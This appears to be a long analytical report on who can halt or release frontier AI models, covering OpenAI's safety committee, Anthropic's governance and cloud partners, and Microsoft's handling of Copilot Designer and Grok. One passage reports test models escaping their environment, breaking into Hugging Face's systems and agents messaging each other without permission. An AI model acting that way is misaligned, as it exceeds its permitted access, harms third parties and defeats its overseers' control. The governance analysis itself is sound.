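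According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds, which cover only certain severe dangers, would allow the release. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the committee was not concerned only with existential risks, and that a chatbot so badly designed that it harmed people's mental health would also be a reason to stop a release.

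The California Attorney General (2025) set out similar conditions in a signed memorandum with OpenAI, adding that the committee must have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the nonprofit. Most of these conditions confirmed powers the committee already had, and the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". Until then, however, the committee's authority came from a resolution of OpenAI's directors, who could have changed it quietly. Now a court in San Francisco can hear disputes over the memorandum, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, though it does not need the attorney general's consent, which is a weakness.

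#### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. The passage that Not For Private Gain quotes does not name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the delays reflected serious disagreements or a few more days of testing. But this is the best evidence that somebody at OpenAI outside its management has held up a release.

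Not For Private Gain is less confident about the committee's capacity. The committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

The coalition's main example is the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion involved more than 17,000 separate actions, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The power to halt releases did not help, because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also oversees development, and might have intervened if it had known that OpenAI's staff had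 seen agents exchanging messages without permission as early as May, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had been told. In 2022, the directors similarly lacked information about the India test.

Almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. When Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, OpenAI had not named one. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is also joining the committee and will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

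### Would a halt bind Microsoft or Amazon?

Neither attorney general's document mentions Microsoft, Amazon or any other host. In the California memorandum, the committee oversees the practices of "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates", meaning the nonprofit and the companies it controls. OpenAI does not control Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of the new company. The memorandum also applies only to its parties, OpenAI and the attorney general. A halt therefore binds OpenAI and its subsidiaries, and neither text extends it to anyone else. Whether it would reach Microsoft indirectly has to be inferred and depends heavily on timing.

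If the committee halted a model a week before launch, it could also tell OpenAI's company not to send the weights to Microsoft, since its approval right ought to cover an action that clearly affects safety. This would be easier than in 2022, because OpenAI no longer has to train its models on Azure. If OpenAI trained this model on Amazon's machines, Microsoft might not have a copy.

Microsoft could reply that its licence entitles it to the model. The published terms contain no delivery date and no exception for safety halts, and the best evidence for an exception is Altman's testimony that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialises. If he was wrong, OpenAI would have to either defy the committee or break its contract with Microsoft. Its directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, so they ought to break the contract and have the company pay any damages.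 The California memorandum would not excuse OpenAI from paying, because it does not alter the company's agreements with others.

The committee would have much less power if it found the fault two months after launch. OpenAI could close ChatGPT and its own API that day, but Microsoft would already have the weights and a licence to them through 2032, and no published term lets OpenAI recall them. Microsoft would also have to stop selling the model if it may sell a model only while OpenAI does, but it could continue if Altman meant only that OpenAI must have released the model first. In that case the decision would be Microsoft's, though it might well agree to stop for the sake of its own customers.

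Amazon now offers OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and as far as outsiders know it has nothing like Microsoft's long-term licence. It presumably hosts the models under a commercial contract that OpenAI negotiated after the attorneys general had set their conditions. OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first on safety questions, so they arguably should have insisted on a right to recall a model for safety reasons, as they could have done. The companies have not published the contract's terms. Without a recall right, a halt would bind Amazon no more than it binds Microsoft. Even with one, Amazon's staff would have to switch off the copy themselves. In March 2026, stopping OpenAI's stateless APIs required only OpenAI and Microsoft to act. Since the end of April, it may also require Amazon and any other cloud provider that OpenAI has added.

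## Anthropic and its cloud partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic has three cloud partners that compete with one another, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas OpenAI relied on a single hyperscaler for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

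Much of the detail became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document in which a US company describes itself to investors before a public share sale. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the statement's 33 exhibits, which include charter documents, financing agreements, leases, and the agreements that set up Anthropic's unusual system of control. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding. The list does not include the contracts under which Amazon and Google sell Claude, which would normally contain any right to recall a model. The filing is therefore a much better source on who owns and controls Anthropic than on who can take Claude off a partner's cloud.

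### Money in both directions

Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, with $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Another $15 billion is available. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

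Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock under an agreement of March 2026, which also offered up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. Google can delay part of that money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, though Anthropic says it has usually beaten them. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Google bought roughly another $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed, which halved the remaining offer. Fortune (2026) had reported a Google commitment of up to $40 billion, so the public accounts do not quite agree on the total. Microsoft joined late and committed less, pledging $5 billion at the end of 2025.

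In return, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than the few billion dollars it had committed to Amazon and Google in 2024. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum spending from an amended filing.

| Partner | Money put into Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending with the partner | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion by June 2026 | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
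| Google | at least $22.5 billion by November 2026 | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in 2025 | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computers. It can end one of the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, although it can also drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Under its much looser deal with SpaceXAI, another supplier, either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

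A contract to pay for computers makes it expensive to delay a model's release, though it does not oblige anyone to release one. If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months because of a safety problem, it would owe Amazon and Google roughly $14 billion between them during that time, assuming the payments fall evenly over the years. Its revenue would probably grow more slowly, and Google could then defer some of its finance. Anthropic could afford this for a while. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. A smaller developer with the same contracts could not wait nearly as long.

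Amazon, Google and Microsoft depend less on Anthropic as a customer than Anthropic depends on them as suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the yearly value of Anthropic's spending commitments equals about 4% of revenue for Google's parent company, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Anthropic matters much more as an investment. Amazon values its holding at $238.7 billion, over twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. An investor with that much at stake has reason to fear a scandal over an unsafe model, but also to dislike a long delay.

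### Owners without votes

In its preliminary prospectus, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the listing and Google 13.7%. Both stakes consist of Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. These shares carry the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no votes except where the law requires them. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally turn into Class A shares, and the buyer could vote.

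The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Amazon's projected stake is above its cap, perhaps because Amazon waived the limit, which it is free to do, or because the two percentages count different shares. The cap earlier stopped $6.2 billion of Amazon's loans from converting into stock. But a limit that the investor can lift on its own does little to protect Anthropic, and more likely serves the investor's legal or accounting purposes.

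Those leftover loans give Amazon a different kind of leverage. When they fall due, Amazon may choose to recover them by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon collects its customers' payments for Claude and passes them on after taking a fee, so it may be able to settle the debt by keeping money it has already collected. Few investors also hold so much of a company's income, though this would not give Amazon a say over any model.

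No cloud company had a seat on Anthropic's board before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

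Amazon and Google both had a right to be consulted in 2024, and it is unclear whether those rights continued after the listing. The prospectus is of limited help in finding such influence because Anthropic identifies its principal holders and related parties by voting stock. As Cape Fear Advisors noted, this leaves Anthropic's largest commercial relationships out of the sections meant to disclose dealings with insiders.

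### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This legal form does not determine who picks the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's main innovation was to add a trust that holds a special class of shares.

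Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as people who have no financial interest in the company and who know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. The trust's Class T stock pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary shareholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Anthropic's seven co-founders control nearly everything else. A company they own jointly holds a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if Amazon bought every Class A share on the market, it would lose any vote on which the founders voted together. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control ends once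 the number of them in the joint company has been below three for 90 days. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

The trust can choose most of the directors, and the founders choose the rest. In October, however, the trustees had left one of the trust's four seats empty, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three others. The chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie. Until the trustees chose a fourth director, Amodei could win any vote in which the two halves of the board disagreed.

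*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the filing, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. It was reasonable then to wonder whether Amazon and Google would be among those stockholders. Loops later found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

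Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get a separate class of stock for such occasions. It carries votes on only a few matters, and they lose it if they go to work for a competitor. On this reading, Anthropic's founders and staff can dismantle the trust together but the cloud companies cannot, which answers part of the older worry. Staff of an AI company may be more willing than its investors to defend a safety rule, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided almost unanimously with their chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him.

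Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is fair for releases, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a particular model, while Anthropic's trustees can only change who sits on the board and hope the new directors take a different view. Changing the board could take weeks, much longer than the morning it takes to release a model.

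### Who approves a release

Anthropic decides on releases under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduced in September 2023. The policy bases a model's safeguards on its capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

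The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the clearest procedure for releasing a model. Staff test the model and write a Capability Report on what it can do. If it needs stronger protection, they also write a Safeguards Report on whether the protection is good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether to release the model. The directors and the trustees receive the reports before the release but do not have to consent to it. The directors approve changes to the policy, with advice from the trustees.

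Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, has been the Responsible Scaling Officer since 2024. Both people with the power to approve a model therefore belong to the group that holds the founders' share, and both have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. The procedure guards against the problem that OpenAI's directors had in 2022, because Anthropic's directors can read the review report themselves instead of relying on the chief executive's word for what it found, but they still have to be willing to object to it.

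Anthropic has revised the policy several times, most heavily in early 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz noticed the same distinction in the filing. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it will slow development of the most capable models only if its competitors do too. This would reassure investors, but it may disappoint anyone who hoped Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model while Google sold an equally dangerous one.

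#### Safeguards on a partner's cloud

Anthropic's 2024 policy covered models that run on other companies' computers. For the third level, Anthropic had to document how a model would meet the safety criteria in a partner's environment with different safeguards. A partner may therefore use different tools to meet the same standard. Amazon, for example, may block questions about nerve agents with a different filter from Anthropic's, if Anthropic is satisfied that it works. Amazon's staff then have to keep the filter working. Because the rule requires documents, its value depends on how thoroughly Anthropic checks them.

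All traffic to Claude Fable 5 is stored for up to 30 days, a rule that Amazon does not apply to most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock. This difference is the most concrete sign that a safeguard is tied to the model rather than the cloud platform, and it suggests that Anthropic asked for the rule.

Stored traffic helps detect misuse that no single message reveals. Someone who wants malicious software can split the work into forty requests that each look like ordinary programming. A filter that judges each request separately may pass all forty, but a reviewer who can see a month of requests together is much more likely to notice the misuse.

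A bank or hospital may not want its questions stored at all. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, and notes that Anthropic discusses it in the filing. If that is right, Anthropic has kept a safeguard that loses it business, on a partner's cloud as well as its own.

#### The days before a launch

A partner that wants to offer a model on the day of its release needs a working copy beforehand. Until the release, only Anthropic has the right to decide whether the model comes out, but the partner may already be able to run it. Amazon, which has its own licence, could in principle test an unreleased Claude model on its own customers, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India. The main reason for Amazon not to do so is that it would damage a relationship in which it has invested $18 billion, and this restrains it more than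 any safety board has so far restrained a company.

### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic calls AWS its main cloud provider and training partner, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026). AWS also has the most fully documented rules of the three hosts. Anthropic has no access to Amazon's copy of Claude or to what customers ask it, so Amazon has to catch misuse.

A fraud ring might open an AWS account under the name of a marketing firm and use Claude on Bedrock to write letters that appear to come from banks. Claude may refuse some of the requests, since its training is built into the model wherever it runs. To catch the rest, Amazon's automatic systems have to recognise the pattern. Under AWS's abuse policy, Amazon can then ask the customer to explain what it is doing and whether it complies with Amazon's and the model developer's rules. If the answer is unsatisfactory,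 Amazon can suspend the customer's access to Bedrock.

Anthropic can do none of this directly. It wrote some of the rules the customer has broken, but it cannot see the letters or close the account. It can ask Amazon to act. If it lost confidence in Amazon's enforcement, it could presumably refuse to supply its next model, but that would hurt both companies and do nothing about the letters.

The split also hides patterns from both companies. If Anthropic had banned the same ring from its own API the week before and not told Amazon, Amazon would see a new marketing firm with no history. Likewise, if Amazon's reviewers found a way to get past Claude's refusals, Anthropic would need to hear about it to protect its own API customers and to train the weakness out of the next version. Whether the companies routinely exchange such reports matters more to Claude's safety than who owns how many shares.

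Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 the share was 44%, or roughly $14.5 billion. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, and some of these customers may be using copies of Claude that Anthropic runs itself. Even so, Anthropic has to rely on others to monitor a large part of Claude's use.

### How Google's and Microsoft's services differ

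Like Amazon, Google runs a copy of Claude and sells access to it. The main difference is in Google's interests, since its Gemini models are among Claude's strongest rivals and Anthropic plans to buy much more computing capacity on Google's own chips. Anthropic expects the capacity delivered from 2028 to 2031 to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion.

Microsoft's arrangement was different at first. When it began selling Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, it was a reseller, and the model ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure while Azure handled access and billing. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault, it could have stopped Claude for Foundry's customers without Microsoft's help, as it could for users of its own app.

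Microsoft was in a similar position when it put Claude into its own products. In September 2025 it added Claude as an option in Copilot, its office assistant, and at first sent those requests to machines outside its own cloud. Microsoft held a copy of OpenAI's models and could keep running them in Copilot even if asked to stop, but it depended on Anthropic's service for Claude.

Such an advantage can shrink. Anthropic has since committed to spending $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computers, and if it serves Claude from them, Microsoft could physically interrupt the service even though Anthropic operates it. But interrupting a service is less worrying for safety than continuing one against the developer's wishes.

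### One decision-maker or a joint board

The procedure in Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft no role in releasing a model. Anthropic could still have a private arrangement with one of them, since Microsoft and OpenAI had been reviewing models together for about two years before they publicly described their joint board. If Anthropic decides alone, it has the right and the ability to release a model. It also has the right to withdraw one, at least from its own services, but it needs Amazon and Google to act on the copies in their clouds. The largest known withdrawal so far, in June 2026, began with an order from the US government, not with any of the partners.

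One practical reason to leave the decision with Anthropic is that only Anthropic can keep a model from everybody. If Amazon's testers disliked a new Claude model and kept it off Bedrock, a customer could buy it from Google instead, probably after a few days spent adapting its software. A joint board would make sense if it included all the partners, but then three companies that compete with Anthropic and with each other would see the test results of its unreleased models. Even if Google sincerely believed that a rival to Gemini needed another two months of testing, nobody could tell whether commercial interest had influenced its judgment.

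Competition law is a further obstacle to giving partners a vote on releases. The UK's competition authority cleared Google's partnership partly because the agreements gave Google no right of consent over what Anthropic did, and a vote would be such a right. There is also little evidence that partners are more cautious than developers. By most accounts, it was Microsoft that skipped the joint board in India.

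The case against a single decision-maker starts from the fact that both people who decide at Anthropic are founders. They may be conscientious, and Anthropic has a better record of publishing its reasoning than most competitors. But the directors can only object after the decision, the trustees can only replace the directors, and the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trustees. No outside party with a copy of the model has to agree before its public release, whereas in OpenAI's early partnership one did, at least in theory.

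The hosts also know things that Anthropic does not. Amazon sees how businesses use Claude on Bedrock, and it would be among the first to learn that a model gives dangerous advice in, for example, a pharmacy's software. A developer that decides alone lacks that knowledge unless the host shares it. This is the stronger of the two objections because it would hold even if Anthropic's founders had only good motives.

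Amazon does not necessarily need a vote, because Anthropic could get most of the benefit from two clauses in its hosting contracts. One would require the host to report serious misuse or faults within a day or so, and the other would require it to switch off its copy when Anthropic asks on safety grounds. With both in place, a single decision-maker would be better than a joint board, since it would be faster and make responsibility clearer. Anthropic was in a good position to insist on these terms in 2026, when its partners were offering it tens of billions of dollars and competing to sell its models. The contracts that would show whether it did are not public.

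## When a cloud company must judge another company's model: Copilot Designer and Grok on Azure

A cloud company that sells another developer's model will eventually receive reports of problems with it. Amazon's handling of such reports about Claude is mostly private, but Microsoft's is better documented in two cases. In the first, a Microsoft engineer complained for months about Copilot Designer, an image generator built on an OpenAI model. The second involves Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft sells Grok on Azure although Microsoft's own tests rated it less safe than comparable models there.

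### An engineer's complaint about Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer turns a written request into a picture. Microsoft built it on DALL·E 3, an image model that OpenAI released in October 2023. That December, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a flaw that let him bypass some of the safeguards against harmful images. According to The Durango Herald, he worked on AI products for retail customers. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that he tested the image tool in his free time.

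Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI himself, and he did. The advice made some sense because only OpenAI could retrain DALL·E 3. But Microsoft was selling a product built on the model and had much closer links with OpenAI than one employee did. Microsoft and OpenAI also had their joint board, though an image generator may have fallen below its thresholds.

On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn to OpenAI's board, which had changed members three weeks earlier when Altman returned. He urged the board to suspend DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's products and API. He thought filters could not make up for harmful material in the training data, so he wanted OpenAI to start its review with that data. He also told Microsoft, his employer, about the letter because it had an observer on OpenAI's board. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the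 letter, and he did.

Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, told a committee of Microsoft's directors that the lawyers had never explained the demand. He did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on. The lawyers may have had an ordinary reason, since companies often ask people not to publicise a flaw before it is fixed, but they could have briefly told him so.

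In late January 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift, allegedly made by a group that shared ways around the safeguards of tools such as Microsoft's. Jones then wrote to members of Congress from Washington State and to the state's attorney general. OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated his report when it arrived and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems, but Jones had written in December that the flaw was still there. Neither side published enough detail to settle the disagreement, though a full account might have helped people misuse the tool.

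Jones's December letter asked OpenAI to suspend the model only in OpenAI's own products and API, which would have left Copilot Designer available. By February he was asking Microsoft to take Copilot Designer itself out of use. He posted this request on an internal channel for senior leaders, where it drew more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board committee on public policy.

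By then Jones was less concerned about the flaw than about the product itself, which he argued added harmful content to innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", it sometimes added a woman in underwear to the scene. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in its documentation of DALL·E 3 before Jones began testing, so his account is not the only evidence for this. If Microsoft would not withdraw the product, he wanted it to warn users and raise the app's age rating, which was "E for Everyone". He wrote that Microsoft had done neither.

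Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter and declined to comment further. Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems. Jones had already told the directors about one of those channels, an email address that reached five employees and issued no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that reports about the product sent there did not reach its team. Microsoft's answer was therefore weak on the most important point, whether reports reached the people responsible for the product. The Sydney case in India had already shown how easily a complaint could go unread, and this time the complaint came from an employee who kept repeating it.

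Microsoft changed the product, but much less than Jones had asked. Thurrott mentions safeguards against pornographic deepfakes that Microsoft added before the March letters. Within days of those letters, CNBC found that the tool was refusing some of the requests Jones had complained about. As with Bing Chat, Microsoft could make these changes without OpenAI because they were to the software around the model.

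Microsoft treated its Copilot chatbot the same way that February, after the chatbot told a user who described having post-traumatic stress that it did not care whether they lived or died. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that Microsoft strengthened its filters and blamed people who had deliberately tried to fool the system. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had published another disturbing exchange, denied using any trick.

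Jones contrasted Microsoft with Google, which had just suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after complaints about offensive and inappropriate images. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google made both the model and the product. Microsoft could still have taken down Copilot Designer without OpenAI's consent, but it chose to keep the product running with tighter filters.

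### Grok arrives on Azure

Microsoft checked Grok itself before selling it. It began offering the model in May 2025, telling developers that they could deploy Grok 3 in a few clicks (Microsoft, 2025). The timing was awkward because xAI had fixed its chatbot only days earlier, after it kept bringing up South Africa, and Musk was suing Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), a report in The Verge, describes Nadella pushing to get Grok 3 onto Azure. It was ready just in time for the first day of Microsoft's annual developer conference.

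The next version took much longer. Early in July 2025 the Grok chatbot published pro-Hitler posts on X, Musk's social network, and days later xAI released Grok 4, which Microsoft had been preparing to offer on Azure. According to Warren's unnamed sources, the posts alarmed people inside Microsoft, and its red team spent July attacking the model. One source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft usually offers a new OpenAI model on the day of its release, but in August it was planning a private preview of Grok 4 for a few customers.

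Microsoft would not give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson, so its reasons for the delay are known only at second hand. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Microsoft put it on Azure on 29 September, nearly twelve weeks later. Microsoft announced that the two companies had worked together over the previous month on "responsible design" and had run safety tests on the model. It also warned customers that Grok 4 would need continued attention after they deployed it.

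#### The terms of sale

The announcement described Grok 4 more favourably than did the model card, the page in Azure's catalogue that describes a model to customers. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the model was "less aligned" than the others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. It was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

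Microsoft turned its content filter on by default and advised customers to combine it with standing safety instructions and to test the model themselves before relying on it. The filter might be unable to catch some kinds of harm.

Microsoft also found the later Grok 4.1 Fast less safe than its other direct offerings, and in *grok-4-20-reasoning* it reached the same conclusion about Grok 4.20, reporting higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content. The filter and safety instructions were compulsory for Grok 4.20, but Microsoft warned that they "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It nevertheless made the model generally available, the stage at which a cloud company considers a service ready for ordinary business use.

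Selling a model on these terms is defensible. A model that is less safe than other well-guarded models may still be good enough for summarising contracts. Azure's customers are mostly businesses with their own engineers, and they had a plain warning. Jones could not get one for Copilot Designer, which Microsoft advertised to everyone, including children.

But Microsoft has published no minimum standard for other companies' models. A card that ranks Grok below other models doesn't show how bad a model would have to be for Microsoft to refuse it. The remaining risk passes to customers, who know far less about Grok than Microsoft does. A small firm that builds a tutoring assistant on Grok 4.20 is supposed to find and fix whatever Microsoft's filter misses.

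xAI has some rights over these customers too. Under the contract terms that Microsoft sets for Azure, customers must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI can enforce it against them directly. This is a right to sue or complain, and not a switch. As with Claude on Bedrock, only the host can cut a customer off.

### After the image scandal

Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, Grok generated and publicly shared about 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent, and about 23,000 of the images probably depicted children. These figures come from the OECD's incident-monitoring entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which also reports that xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January xAI announced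 it had blocked everyone on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

xAI could do this alone because it made the model and ran the service. Microsoft had nothing equivalent to withdraw, since the Grok models it sold on Azure produced only text. It still had to decide whether to go on doing business with the developer, and within weeks it was selling more of xAI's models.

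On 19 February Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio, its tool for building chat assistants. Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* does not mention the scandal, but it states that the model cannot generate images. Only users in the United States could use the model, and only after their organisation's administrator turned it on. These limits were sensible, but Microsoft did not present them as a response to January's events, and they may have been its normal caution with a preview. Eight days later, according to Moneypenny's *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on Azure. By August it was offering a preview of Grok 4.6, also limited to text.

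A developer that lets millions of such images through on X has shown something about how it tests and how quickly it reacts. A host relies on both, even though Microsoft could fairly argue that a fault in X's image feature is no evidence against a text model on Azure. Microsoft's own tests also found Grok 4.20 more prone than its rivals to sexual content in text. A pause of a month or two, of the kind Microsoft had imposed in July, would have done Microsoft little harm.

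Instead, Microsoft brought Grok closer to its main products. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* reported in September 2026 that some users could test Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint if their administrators allowed it. The test excluded customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and European Free Trade Association countries.

### Whose models the rules cover

Microsoft's detailed public policy on dangerous models, the Frontier Governance Framework, mostly covers models Microsoft makes. It tracks five capabilities: cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks on a model as an early warning. If the results suggest a dangerous capability, testers examine the model more deeply and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical.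 Microsoft does not yet have agreed thresholds for loss of human control or manipulation.

Microsoft must add safeguards to a model rated high or critical before deploying it. Executives can approve the model only if the safeguards lower the risk to medium or low. If the safeguards cannot do this, Microsoft has promised to pause both development and deployment. For the models it covers, this rule sets the kind of minimum that the Grok cards lack.

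Another company's model comes under the framework if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into its original training. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which puts the limit at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as adapting Grok to answer questions about tax law, would use a tiny fraction of that.

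The framework might also cover other companies' models, because one sentence applies the early-warning tests to "any model" that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act, and Grok 4 may well qualify. But the framework's stated scope is Microsoft's own ("first party") development of frontier models, and those laws place most of their duties on the developer, so it probably covers only Microsoft's models. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, is likewise about the frontier models that Amazon develops, so it does not set a standard for Claude on Bedrock.

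Other companies' models fall under Microsoft's general programme for responsible AI, which covers everything it deploys and includes the red team's tests. That programme is the right place to handle most of what went wrong with Grok, since none of the five capabilities covers antisemitic posts or sexualised pictures. It is less reassuring for a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Microsoft would have to meet a published standard before selling such a model of its own, but if xAI or OpenAI had built it, the published standard would be the developer's and Microsoft would run its own tests against criteria that outsiders cannot see.

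A host has practical reasons to rely on a developer's tests, since the developer has the best access to its model and the host cannot repeat every test on the thousands of models it offers. But very few of those models are near the frontier, and Microsoft already red-teams the most important ones. Applying its own thresholds to these frontier models would not be much extra work, and would help most when a developer has been careless.

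Microsoft's newest rules are narrower still, since they apply only to its in-house MAI models. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that in September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct that forbids these models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning. Microsoft AI, the division that trains the models, wrote the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which was open for public consultation. The code would not cover GPT, Claude or Grok, which users could choose from a new menu in Word that Windows Central described on the day of Bishop's article.

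### A host's own review or a joint one

The main advantage of a host's own review is that the host can act without consulting the developer for long. Microsoft could add a filter to Copilot Designer in days and hold Grok 4 back from Azure for twelve weeks. Anyone could still use Grok 4 through xAI during those weeks. A joint review before release could have protected xAI's users too, but delaying a release costs both companies all their sales of the model, so there is more pressure to skip the review. A host's own review can also face deadline pressure, as Grok 3's did when Nadella wanted the model ready for a conference.

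A host also learns less about the model. Microsoft can send Grok thousands of prompts and count the bad answers. It has a copy of the weights, so it could examine the model more closely if its contract allows. But it did not choose the training data or see the decisions that shaped the model, and it cannot easily remove a tendency the model learned in training. Jones faced this problem with DALL·E 3. He believed the fault lay in the training data, which only OpenAI could change, while Microsoft, his employer, could only filter the results. A joint review includes the developer's staff. Microsoft's month of work with xAI was a partial substitute, but Grok was still the least aligned of the models Microsoft compared.

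The host's own review makes responsibility clearer than a joint board does, at least when the host publishes its findings. Microsoft and OpenAI never published a decision of their joint board, and several witnesses later disagreed about what it had approved. Microsoft published its verdict on Grok on the page where customers buy the model. If Grok 4.20 produces hateful text in a customer's product, Microsoft can hardly claim that it did not know of the risk, but it would answer that it warned the customer and required the filter.

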